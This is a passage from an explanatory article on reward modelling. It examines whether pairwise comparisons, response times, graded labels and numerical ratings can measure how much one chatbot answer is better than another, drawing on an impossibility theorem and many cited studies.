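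|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 1 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Cover letter | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Birthday poem | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall | | Chatbot 1 ahead by 99.6 | Chatbot 2 ahead by 0.3 |

Both developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better. If they hire raters who judge exactly as they would, both will get the same data: one win for chatbot 1 and two for chatbot 2. Counting wins favors chatbot 2, which is a very bad choice for the health developer.

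The theorem generalises this. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, no algorithm that uses only these comparisons can pick the most preferred chatbot for every possible preference and every set of available chatbots. The proof has four steps.

1. Let there be only two chatbots to choose from, each better than the other on at least one prompt.
2. Take two preferences that agree on every prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that one favors chatbot 1 overall and the other favors chatbot 2.
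3. Every same-prompt comparison comes out the same way under both preferences, so the two datasets are identical, however large they are.
4. The algorithm therefore picks the same chatbot in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong.

Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the algorithm picks chatbot 1 with probability q, it fails one developer with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, and one of these probabilities is at least a half.

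In this proof, Whitfill and Slocum consider only the developer's preference, so the raters never disagree or make mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that a similar problem can arise with just one prompt and two responses when comparisons come from many people with different preferences.

Comparisons can still work well most of the time under the theorem. If one chatbot is better on every prompt, comparisons will identify it. The difficulty comes from trade-offs, which training can create because a single set of parameters has to serve every prompt and stay close to the original chatbot. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 held-out examples and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average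 loss fell. Some of that may be overfitting rather than a forced trade-off, but the result shows that training on comparisons can make some answers worse while improving the average.

### Which questions avoid the problem?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat data as sufficient for a purpose when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. Same-prompt comparisons fail this test for choosing between chatbots, because the two developers in the table produce the same data but need different chatbots.

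Whitfill and Slocum also worked out what the data would have to determine. Two reward functions express the same preference over chatbots exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

The constant b(x) can differ between prompts, but the factor a must be the same for every prompt. Multiplying every score for birthday poems by 1,000 would turn the poem's 0.2 into 200, more than the value of the medical correction, without changing the result of any same-prompt comparison. Such comparisons therefore don't provide a common unit for measuring improvements across prompts.

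A threshold question can supply one, even though it has only two possible answers. Suppose the dangerous medical answer is worth 0 to both developers, while the corrected one is worth 100 to the health developer and 0.1 to the writing-tool developer. If raters are asked whether the corrected answer is worth at least 1, the health developer's rater says yes and the writing-tool developer's rater says no. The datasets now differ, so the third step of the proof fails. Whitfill and Slocum classify a training method that uses binary ratings of single responses as ordinal, but their theorem covers only pairwise comparisons.

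One fixed threshold isn't enough. If the medical correction were worth 0.3 to one developer and 0.5 to another, both would say no at t = 1, but they would need different chatbots because the two style improvements are together worth 0.4. Asking at more thresholds reduces how much worse the chosen chatbot can be than the best one. Once the answers have placed every output's value within an interval of width ε, a developer can use the midpoints as estimates and choose the chatbot with the higher total. Over k prompts, this choice is at most kε worse than the best one. Same-prompt comparisons provide no such limit, however many the developer collects.

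The scale has to be the same for all prompts. If raters take 0.6 to mean "good for a poem" on poems and "good for medical advice" on medical advice, each prompt has its own unit and the theorem applies again.

Comparisons can also avoid the theorem's limits if they span prompts. A developer could ask, "Would you rather correct the medical answer or improve both the letter and the poem?" The health developer would choose the medical correction, and the writing-tool developer would choose the style improvements. But such questions become impractical when chatbots differ on thousands of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

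*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) tests a simpler kind of cross-prompt comparison, in which the rater compares answers to two different prompts. This is meant to reduce labelling errors, since answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and are easier to tell apart. In the paper's simulations, these comparisons produced better reward models.

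Comparisons of this kind solve only part of the trade-off problem. Suppose a rater ranks the dangerous medical answer below both versions of the poem and the corrected answer above both. The medical improvement must then be larger than the poem's, because it covers the whole distance between the two poems and more. If the dangerous answer instead ranked between the two poems, the order alone wouldn't show which improvement was larger.

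Another way to measure improvements is to offer choices between lotteries, as in the version of BDM that rewards people with chances of winning a prize. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates the theorem behind this method, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. By this theorem, anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy four axioms of rationality chooses as if maximizing expected utility. So if such a rater is indifferent between a decent answer and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best answer and a 30% chance of the worst, the rater values the decent answer at 70% of the way from worst to best.

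Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still applies to lotteries over the answers to one prompt, however, because their proof already assumes that the two preferences agree about such lotteries. These lotteries give every prompt its own scale from worst to best but no way to convert between the scales, so a lottery has to include answers to different prompts. For example, the developer could offer a choice between a certain improvement to the poem and a chance p of correcting the medical answer. The health developer would be indifferent at p = 0.002, because 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, so the medical correction is worth 500 improved poems. The writing-tool developer would choose the improved poem even at p = 1. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices for future work, though raters might well prefer naming a sum of money to weighing a 1 in 500 chance.

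### Can choice frequencies measure strength?

The Bradley–Terry model does infer distances, from how reliably people choose one answer over the other. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the implied gap is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Information about the strength of people's preferences therefore comes from the noise in their choices. Skalse and colleagues likewise note that comparisons contain cardinal information if their errors follow a known pattern of this kind, but only ordinal information if there are no errors. If A always beats B, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite and the model's scores depend on when and how training stops.

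In principle, pairwise comparisons could measure even very large gaps, but the number of judgements needed rises quickly as the gap grows. The standard error of the estimated gap after n judgements of one pair is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which gives the following figures.

| Share choosing A | Implied gap | Judgements needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 |
| 75% | 1.1 | about 530 |
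| 99% | 4.6 | about 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | about 100,000 |

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved a version of this for reward models that are linear in an output's features. When such a model learns from choices alone, its estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards.

How often raters prefer one answer to another depends on how easily they can tell which is better, as well as on how much the difference matters. Collecting more judgements wouldn't fix this. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair of answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake with a pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size. If 99% of raters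 notice the spelling mistake but only 70% recognise the dangerous advice, the model even rates correcting the spelling as the larger improvement, with a score gap of 4.6 compared with 0.85 for the health advice.

Sun and colleagues state what must be true for the frequency of a preference to be a fair measure of its strength. Every answer must have a fixed true value, each rater must add a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two answers must follow the same logistic distribution for every pair. The unit of reward is then the typical size of the bias, which stays the same across topics such as spelling and pharmacology only if raters' biases vary by the same amount in both.

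Nobody can check assumptions like these from the choices alone. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) stress in *Time Will Tell* that noisy choices don't reveal even the direction of a preference without some assumption about the noise. For example, suppose a rater's momentary feeling favors A by 1 point 60% of the time and B by 4 points the other 40%. The rater chooses A more often, although B is better by 1 point on average.

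Whitfill and Slocum also object that real datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. This objection is weaker because a neural network can pool similar pairs. It may be trained on thousands of pairs in which one answer misspells a word, each compared once, and learn how often raters prefer the correct spelling. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, more than 26,000 for each chatbot. A reward model typically gets one comparison for every two answers. They nevertheless proved that a network trained on enough comparisons approaches the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward varies smoothly, few choices are nearly certain and the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold. Pooling can therefore make up for having one judgement per pair, but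 it can't distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people would pay for improvements don't follow a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This seems mistaken, because the model assumes logistic noise in people's judgments of a given pair but doesn't restrict how the true gaps in value vary from one pair to another.

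### Is the right order enough?

Developers could reply that they never needed the distances. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, a property they call order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, any two different prompt–answer pairs should satisfy

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

If a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, its score can be any strictly increasing function of the true score. An ordinary classifier can also aim for such a score. It takes one answer at a time and predicts whether that answer won its comparison, and the developer uses its output as the score.

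Order is enough for choosing the best of several answers, which is how Sun and colleagues tested their reward models. For each prompt, they generated 500 answers and kept the one with the highest score. Changing the gaps between scores without changing their order wouldn't have affected the selection. They needed only the order within each prompt, because choosing a better poem for one prompt doesn't make the medical answer to another worse.

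In reinforcement learning, the distances between the values of answers matter because the chatbot answers with some randomness and training maximises its average reward. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a mediocre answer is worth 50, an excellent one 80 and a dangerous one 0. A chatbot that is excellent 90% of the time and dangerous 10% of the time averages 72, which is better than always being mediocre. If the dangerous answer is worth −500 instead, the average falls to 22, which is worse than always being mediocre, even though the order of the three answers hasn't changed.

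Distances also affect the result when the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the formula for the chatbot that maximises reward minus this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

Here π_ref(y) is the original chatbot's probability of giving answer y, π*(y) is the new chatbot's probability, and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 between A and B multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 400.

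Some developers change the distances between rewards on purpose. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt from each reward, then replacing the result r with log σ(r). Answers to the same prompt stay in the same order, but raising a poor answer from r = −2 to 0 now adds 1.43 to the reward, while raising a good one from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. Training therefore favors improving poor answers over improving good ones.

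*InfAlign* (2024) goes further and uses only the order of answers within each prompt. It converts an answer's reward into its rank among the original chatbot's answers to that prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the method robust to errors in the learned distances between answers. But moving from the middle of the scale to the top counts equally for a birthday poem and a question about drug interactions, so the method fixes the trade-off between prompts without any evidence about what raters would want.

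Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distances between scores also affect how quickly a chatbot improves in training. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the answers that the chatbot is likely to write, which makes training slow. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. In a simplified setting, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

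However, the raters' true distances aren't always the best ones to train on. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues sometimes got better results from a learned reward model than from the ground-truth reward, because the learned scores were more spread out. A developer can change the distances between scores to speed up training, but still needs evidence about the true distances to decide which improvements are worth making something else worse.

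### Looking for strength in other signals

The simplest source of such evidence is a graded comparison. The scaled Bradley–Terry loss gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", but that factor is arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces it with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model learns the rewards together with cut-offs on the gap between two responses' rewards, and a gap above the highest cut-off corresponds to "much better". On held-out data, the predicted strength was within one level of the rater's about 85% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only a few levels. The method also can't make "much better" mean the same size of difference on every prompt.

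Other researchers have tried to infer strength without asking for it. People usually choose faster when they have a clear preference, and a developer can record response times for almost nothing. Sawarni and colleagues use a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. Evidence for A or B builds up noisily, at an average rate equal to the reward gap d, and the person chooses when it reaches a fixed level. With that level set to 1,

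P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)) and average time = tanh(d) / d

At a gap of 2, people choose A 98.2% of the time and take 0.48 units of time on average. At a gap of 4, they choose A 99.97% of the time and take 0.25 units. The choices hardly change, but the time falls by almost half, so response times still carry information about the strength of a preference when the choices no longer do. Sawarni and colleagues avoided the exponential growth in error by combining choices with response times. But they simulated all the response times in their experiments with the same drift-diffusion model, so the experiments don't show that real raters behave this way.

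Response times can also help when the noise is unknown. In the example where a rater chooses A 60% of the time although B is better on average, the choices of B come from strong momentary feelings, so they should be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that if choices of the less popular option are not too fast, the more popular option is at least as good, whatever the shape of the noise.

The strength of a preference is hard to infer from response time when raters compare chatbot answers, because they spend most of that time reading. Speed may also reflect how easy a difference is to see rather than how much it matters. A rater can spot a spelling mistake in a second but might need a minute to work out that some medical advice is dangerous. A developer who equated speed with strength would then treat the spelling mistake as the more important problem.

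ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed, makes weaker assumptions. It treats response time, or any other signal of strength, only as a way to rank comparisons, and only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as the judgements of one rater. A slow reader's times therefore never compete with a fast reader's. Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to put its gaps in the same order. If d₁, d₂, …, dₖ are the gaps between chosen and rejected answers in that order, the model maximises the product over j of

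exp(dⱼ) / (exp(dⱼ) + exp(dⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(dₖ) + 1)

Each factor is the probability of picking the next-strongest comparison from those that remain. The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. It always comes last, which pushes the real gaps above zero. For a group with one comparison, the formula becomes exp(d)/(exp(d) + 1), the Bradley–Terry probability.

These groups can mix prompts, so the method can use information that the impossibility theorem excludes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength identifies the reward up to a linear transformation. That would determine the common unit if the signal tracked strength.

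In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. The team then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair. Response times worked poorly, perhaps because they included the time workers spent filling in reasons and other ratings. Using the workers' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

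The best signal was agreement among the four workers, which raised the score by 3.0 points. Using this signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the Bradley–Terry model's final score. But agreement is a choice frequency among four people, so it has the same weakness as the frequencies in the Bradley–Terry model. It can be just as high when one response contains a spelling mistake as when one gives dangerous medical advice.

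## How much more does a numerical rating say, and can it be trusted?

Raters who give numerical ratings state how strong their preferences are, which a developer would otherwise have to infer from choices or response times. A rater who gives answer A about ibuprofen 80 out of 100 and answer B 30 is saying that A is 50 points better, and also that A is good and B is not. But those 50 points measure the difference in value only if the rater uses the scale evenly, and people often don't.

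### What makes a rating cardinal?

Let v be what an output is really worth. Ratings are cardinal if they lie on a straight line,

rating = a · v + c

where a is positive and the same for every output, prompt and rater. The factor a is the unit. The constant c sets where the scale starts and, as with comparisons, can safely differ between prompts.

The steps on a 1-to-5 scale have to be equal, so going from 1 to 2 must be worth as much as going from 4 to 5. A 5 doesn't have to be five times as good as a 1. The scale has no natural zero, so that claim would be as meaningless as saying that 5°C is five times as hot as 1°C.

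If the steps between ratings are unequal, adding up ratings can pick the wrong chatbot, even when the rater puts every answer in the right order. Suppose a rater gives a 1 to answers worth nothing, a 4 to answers worth 45 cents and a 5 to answers worth $1. One chatbot earns two 4s, and another earns a 5 and a 1. The first has the higher total rating, 8 against 6, but its answers are worth 90 cents in total and the second chatbot's are worth $1.

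### How people use rating scales

Some people give inflated scores and others conservative ones, and the same person's scoring habits can change over time. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists these as common problems with scores that comparisons avoid. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) connects the changes over time to what psychologists call recalibration, in which people adjust their internal standards. For example, someone who has only seen robots fall immediately might give a 4 to one that takes three steps before falling, but give the same performance a 2 a week later. This is a particular problem for reward models because the outputs improve during training, and raters' standards are likely to rise with them.

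Raters can also bunch their answers at the ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot, annotators rated these questions from 1 to 5 on three qualities: how much thought they demanded, whether they cited evidence from the paper, and whether they concerned its actual content. After a quarter of the annotations, more than 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5. The researchers did the annotating themselves, so hurried crowdworkers didn't cause this. The team replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question about each quality, using a written standard as the threshold instead of a stated amount t.

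The ratings may have bunched at the ends partly because few questions were of middling quality. In the later yes-or-no judgements, questions by human reviewers passed each check about half the time, while those by one of the AI models passed 1–2% of the time. Whatever the cause, the middle of the scale added little information. If 85% of ratings fall on the two ends, a five-point rating carries at most 1.7 bits, compared with 2.3 bits if raters use all five points equally.

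### Putting raters on the same scale

A simple repair is to standardise each rater's numbers:

standardised rating = (rating − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Standardising turns an 80 from the first into 2 and an 80 from the second into 1.5. This removes differences in how generous raters are and how much of the scale they use. It can't undo bunching, because a rater who used only two values still has only two after rescaling. It doesn't remove drift either, unless the developer standardises each week's ratings separately.

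Standardising can also erase real differences. If one rater has judged only birthday poems and another only medical answers, the formula gives both sets of ratings the same spread, although the quality of a medical answer matters much more. Ratings for the two kinds of prompt are then in different units, a problem that comparisons also have. Developers can largely avoid this by assigning prompts to raters at random.

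An anchored scale gives each level a description, such as "correct, but omits a rare side effect" for 60, or an example answer. These anchors help raters agree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. They don't make the steps between levels equal, since nobody has established that omitting a rare side effect should lower a rating half as much as omitting a common one.

An anchor works better if it is a quantity. For graded comparisons, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think the first response better. Developers can then use 0.75 directly in training. But like any choice frequency, this number measures how many people agree rather than how much the difference matters. Willingness to pay avoids this problem by using money as the anchor.

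### Treating ratings as ordered categories

Developers can also give up the assumption that the steps are equal. Ordinal regression treats each rating as an interval of a hidden score. On a five-point scale, four cut-points ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄ divide the line of possible scores into five intervals. The rater perceives the output's score with some random error and reports the interval in which it falls. If the error is logistic, then

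P(rating is k or lower) = σ(ζₖ − r(x, y))

The probability of a particular rating z is the difference between two such terms, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

loss = −log [σ(ζ_z − r(x, y)) − σ(ζ_{z−1} − r(x, y))]

The second term is 0 for the lowest rating, and the first term is 1 for the highest. Training adjusts the cut-points along with the reward model.

This model can fit ratings that bunch at the ends of the scale. If the cut-points are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, an output with a score of 0 gets a rating of 1 with probability 43%, a 5 with probability 43%, and each of the middle ratings with probability 5%, which is close to the pattern in the IntelliAsk pilot. The model treats the ratings 2, 3 and 4 as narrow intervals that raters seldom choose. For an output with a score of 1, the loss is 0.40 when the rater gives a 5 and 3.24 when the rater gives a 3.

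*Beyond Binary Preferences*, which uses this method for graded comparisons, tests the effect of wrong labels by shifting between a quarter and all of them by one level. The reward model's average score on the RewardBench test stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels, because the cut-points adjusted to the shift. A model that learned the cut-points together with the rewards predicted the strength of preference to within one level on 72.5% of 448 test examples. Fitting cut-points afterwards to reward models trained in other ways achieved at most 48.7%.

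The researchers also proved that if the model places every training example in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by a number above 1 always reduces the loss, so the best values are infinite. They prevented this by adding a penalty on large cut-points. The best Bradley–Terry gap is also infinite when A always beats B.

The cut-points of ordinal regression differ from the thresholds in threshold questions, although a rating of 4 can be read as a yes at the first three cut-points and a no at the fourth. In a threshold question, the developer chooses the threshold t beforehand, in a unit such as dollars, and shows it to the rater. Raters never see cut-points, which the model estimates from their ratings. The unit of a cut-point is the typical size of the raters' random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a developer can't tell from a cut-point of 0.3 what the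 output is worth to anyone. If raters have different cut-points, using a single shared set also hides those differences, and estimating a separate set for each rater takes many ratings per person.

Single ratings still have one advantage over comparisons if raters apply the same cut-points to poems and medical answers, because the model can then place both on the same scale.

R4, a method by Kharyal and colleagues for training robots on ratings, assumes even less. It draws one recording of the robot's behavior from each rating category, ranks the recordings by predicted reward, and uses the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings as its loss. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. An earlier method fixed the boundaries between categories in advance and pulled every recording towards the middle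 of its category. R4 needs no boundaries, so raters can split or merge categories as their standards change.

The team proved that, when ratings contain no errors, the rewards that minimise this loss are exactly those that put every higher-rated recording above every lower-rated one. The true reward is always among them, whereas the earlier method can exclude it. But any other reward that puts the categories in the same order also minimises the loss, however much the distances between categories differ. Using ratings this way is therefore safer, but it loses the information about how much better one output is than another.

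### When is a noisy yes or no better than a biased rating?

Ratings that keep their distances contain much more information per answer than yes-or-no replies, but part of their error may never average out. Measure value on a scale from 0 to 1. With random thresholds, the average reply equals v, and each reply has variance v(1 − v). Suppose a rating equals v plus a bias β plus random noise with variance s². After n independent answers, the mean squared errors of the two averages are

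threshold questions: v(1 − v)/n

numerical ratings: s²/n + β²

If v = 0.5 and s = 0.25, ratings are typically off by a quarter of the scale. Without bias, the error is 0.25/n for threshold questions and 0.0625/n for ratings, so threshold questions need 4 times as many answers for the same accuracy. With a bias of 0.1, the error of the ratings stays above 0.01. Ratings are still better after 10 answers, with an error of 0.016 compared to 0.025, but threshold questions are better from 19 answers on.

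| Bias in the ratings | Threshold questions have the lower error from |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 469 answers |
| 0.05 | 76 answers |
| 0.1 | 19 answers |
| 0.2 | 5 answers |

Few developers collect 19 judgements of one output. But a reward model pools what it learns from similar outputs, so a bias that recurs across thousands of medical answers can matter even if each answer has only one rating.

An unbiased rating between 0 and 1 is never noisier than an answer to a random threshold question. If the rating averages v, its variance is at most v(1 − v), which is the variance of the threshold answer. It reaches that limit only if it is always 0 or 1. Raters who use only the ends of the scale may come close to the limit, and they are often biased as well. Someone who gives a 1 to everything worth more than 0.5 will always give a 1 to an output worth 0.6, a bias of 0.4 that more ratings won't reduce.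 If asked about random thresholds, the same person would say yes 60% of the time.

The calculation favors threshold questions because it assumes they have no bias. That is reasonable for errors in using a scale, such as rating poems generously because they are only poems, provided t has a definite meaning. But errors in judging the output itself affect both threshold questions and numerical ratings. A rater misled by answer B's warm tone will rate it too high and will also say it meets thresholds that it doesn't.

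How the bias is spread matters too. If some raters are too generous by 0.1 and equally many are too strict by 0.1, their biases cancel in the average and act as extra noise. If every rating of every output is 0.1 too high, the error changes no decision between outputs. The harmful biases are those that many raters share and that favor some outputs over others. (Raters who exaggerate on purpose are a separate problem.)

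### When does scoring beat comparing?

A developer can turn any two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, but the result can be less accurate than asking people to compare directly. Ratings would be at least as informative as comparisons if people compared two things by scoring each and subtracting. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued that people don't do this. They gave crowdworkers seven tasks, such as judging the areas of circles, and randomly assigned each worker to score or to compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the later version of this work, reports that direct comparisons of circles were wrong 6% of the time, and comparisons derived from scores 17%. For counting spelling mistakes, the error rates were almost the same, at 40% and 42%. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks.

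A comparison that is less noisy still carries only one bit, so the team worked out how the two effects balance. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the values of k outputs from n answers, spread evenly. Ratings have noise variance s², and comparisons depend on the difference between two values plus noise with variance u². For the best possible method in the worst case, the mean squared error per output is

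ratings: k · s²/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · k · u²/n and (5/κ²) · k · u²/n

The number κ is at most 1/4, and it gets smaller as the range of possible values grows relative to the noise in comparisons.

Both errors contain the same factor k/n, which cancels when a developer compares them, so collecting more answers doesn't change which form is better. That depends on the two noise levels and the range of values. This differs from the trade-off between ratings and threshold questions because Shah and colleagues assume that neither form they compare is biased.

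The theorem doesn't determine exactly where the boundary lies. Even with κ at its maximum, comparisons are certain to be better only if the noise variance of ratings is more than 80 times that of comparisons, and ratings are certain to be better only if it is less than 0.0002 times. Almost all realistic cases fall in between, so Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing.

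They tested comparisons and scores on three of their tasks, using five randomly chosen workers for each estimate. For distances between cities, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For identifying piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two had been about equally noisy, scores did very slightly better, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. But these tasks all have correct numerical answers, whereas a developer has no true values against which to measure the noise in ratings of birthday poems.

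*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds bias to the model of human ratings. A contextual bandit is a simple learning problem in which a system sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, much as a chatbot sees a prompt and gives one answer. The paper assumes that a rater's average rating is an increasing function h(r) of the true reward r. Average ratings therefore put answers in the right order, but the differences between them can be larger or smaller than the differences in true reward.

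Their main example is h(r) = r² on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer worth 0.9 gets 0.81 on average, and an answer worth 0.2 gets 0.04. The distortion is worst near the bottom, where answers worth 0 and 0.1 get average ratings only 0.01 apart. The error of an average of n ratings normally falls as 1/√n. Converting the average back into a reward requires taking its square root, so near the bottom the error in the reward falls only as 1/n^(1/4). The team proved that the reward lost by choosing the wrong action can fall this slowly. Halving the loss then takes 16 times as many ratings instead of 4 times.

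They also found cases in which learning from ratings never reaches the best action, however much data the learner has. This happens when some actions have very few ratings and the noise is occasionally enormous, so a bad action can look excellent by luck. The learner in their proof marks down rarely rated actions, but it bases the correction only on the variance of the noise, and the correction is too small. This result matters less for ordinary rating scales because they limit how high a rating can go. On a slider from 0 to 100, for example, a learner that uses the range can make a large enough correction.

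Comparisons do better in this analysis if they follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the loss falling as 1/√n. But that model assumes that comparisons are unbiased. So Ji and colleagues gave both forms the same bias, with raters comparing h(r) for two answers instead of r. For a choice between two actions whose biased values lie between 0 and 1, they proved that

ratings needed / comparisons needed < s²/4

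Ratings therefore need fewer answers whenever s² is at most 4, even if the typical error is twice the length of the scale. At s = 0.25, they need less than one sixty-fourth as many. Ji and colleagues point out that this contradicts the success of comparisons in practice, and infer that people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings.

The proof's assumptions probably make comparisons look worse than they are. If values lie between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater shown the best and worst possible answers will choose the best only 73% of the time. Most people would do better than that when choosing between a correct medical answer and a dangerous one. So the proof doesn't establish that ratings are 64 times as efficient, but it does show that any advantage of comparisons has to come from people being more accurate when they compare, which only measurements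 can establish.

### Do finer scales help?

Liu, Pan and colleagues report that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 also discarded the strength of preferences. The team collected comparisons graded on four levels, merged the top two levels for training and dropped the rest. The researchers argue that this wastes information, and they work out how much benefit finer labels should bring.

One analysis treats each label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response. A plain comparison is 0 or 1, a comparison that allows ties is 0, 0.5 or 1, and a five-level version might add 0.25 and 0.75. The key assumption is that the average label equals the true share whichever scale people use. Suppose the true share is 80%. A binary label has to be 1 for 80% of raters and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. With three levels, 60% of raters could choose 1 and 40% choose 0.5.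 The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With five levels, 80% could choose 0.75 and 20% choose 1, for a variance of 0.01.

When labels are less random, the reward model has less noise to memorise. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise and helps bound how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Under their assumption, labels on a finer scale never have a higher complexity than binary ones.

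In their experiment, they took the preference shares from a large reward model and generated labels of each kind from those shares. They trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which contains different data from the training set.

| Labels | Accuracy of the Llama model | Accuracy of the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
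| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. On held-out data from the same source as the training set, the differences were under one percentage point. No person gave these labels, so they were unbiased by construction. Human ratings would be biased if people mostly chose the ends of the scale or avoided them, and a finer scale might then make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

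In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) studied how the benefit of a fine rating scale depends on what a developer does with the ratings. They had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand each answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with older and younger relatives at holidays, on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. They then tried to predict how 19 of the workers had answered from the answers of some of the other 20.

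The study compared two methods. One blended the observed distribution of answers with a typical distribution. The other was a small neural network that had learned from other questions how each person's answers related to the group's. To match the accuracy of averaging, the network needed 54% fewer people with 11-point answers and 44% fewer with five-point answers. With binary answers, it needed about 17 people to match averaging over 18.

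The reason is closely related to standardising by rater. To predict what share of people will answer −2 or lower, averaging uses only whether each rating is at or below −2, while the network can also use the exact number. If a person who is usually harsh gives only a −1, others will probably be more positive, and a plain "negative" would hide this. A fine scale thus gives the developer some of the information needed to correct for differences in how people use it.

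The savings are smaller for a task closer to training a reward model. When the team predicted whether people would answer above or below neutral, the network needed 36% fewer people with an 11-point scale and 29% fewer with a five-point scale. Training the network also takes ratings. In Kagrecha and colleagues' worked example, averaging 20 five-point ratings for each of 10,000 items takes 200,000 ratings. The network would need 140,000, plus 20,000 for training, which is 20% fewer ratings overall.

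These figures compare two ways of combining answers on the same scale, so they don't show that 11-point ratings beat binary ones. The team got all its binary and five-point answers by converting the 11-point ones, and people might have answered a direct yes-or-no question differently. The network learned each person's habits from hundreds of answers to questions that everyone answered, whereas reward-model datasets usually spread prompts over many raters and collect only a few judgements of each output.

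## What does each kind of answer mean when the rater is unsure?

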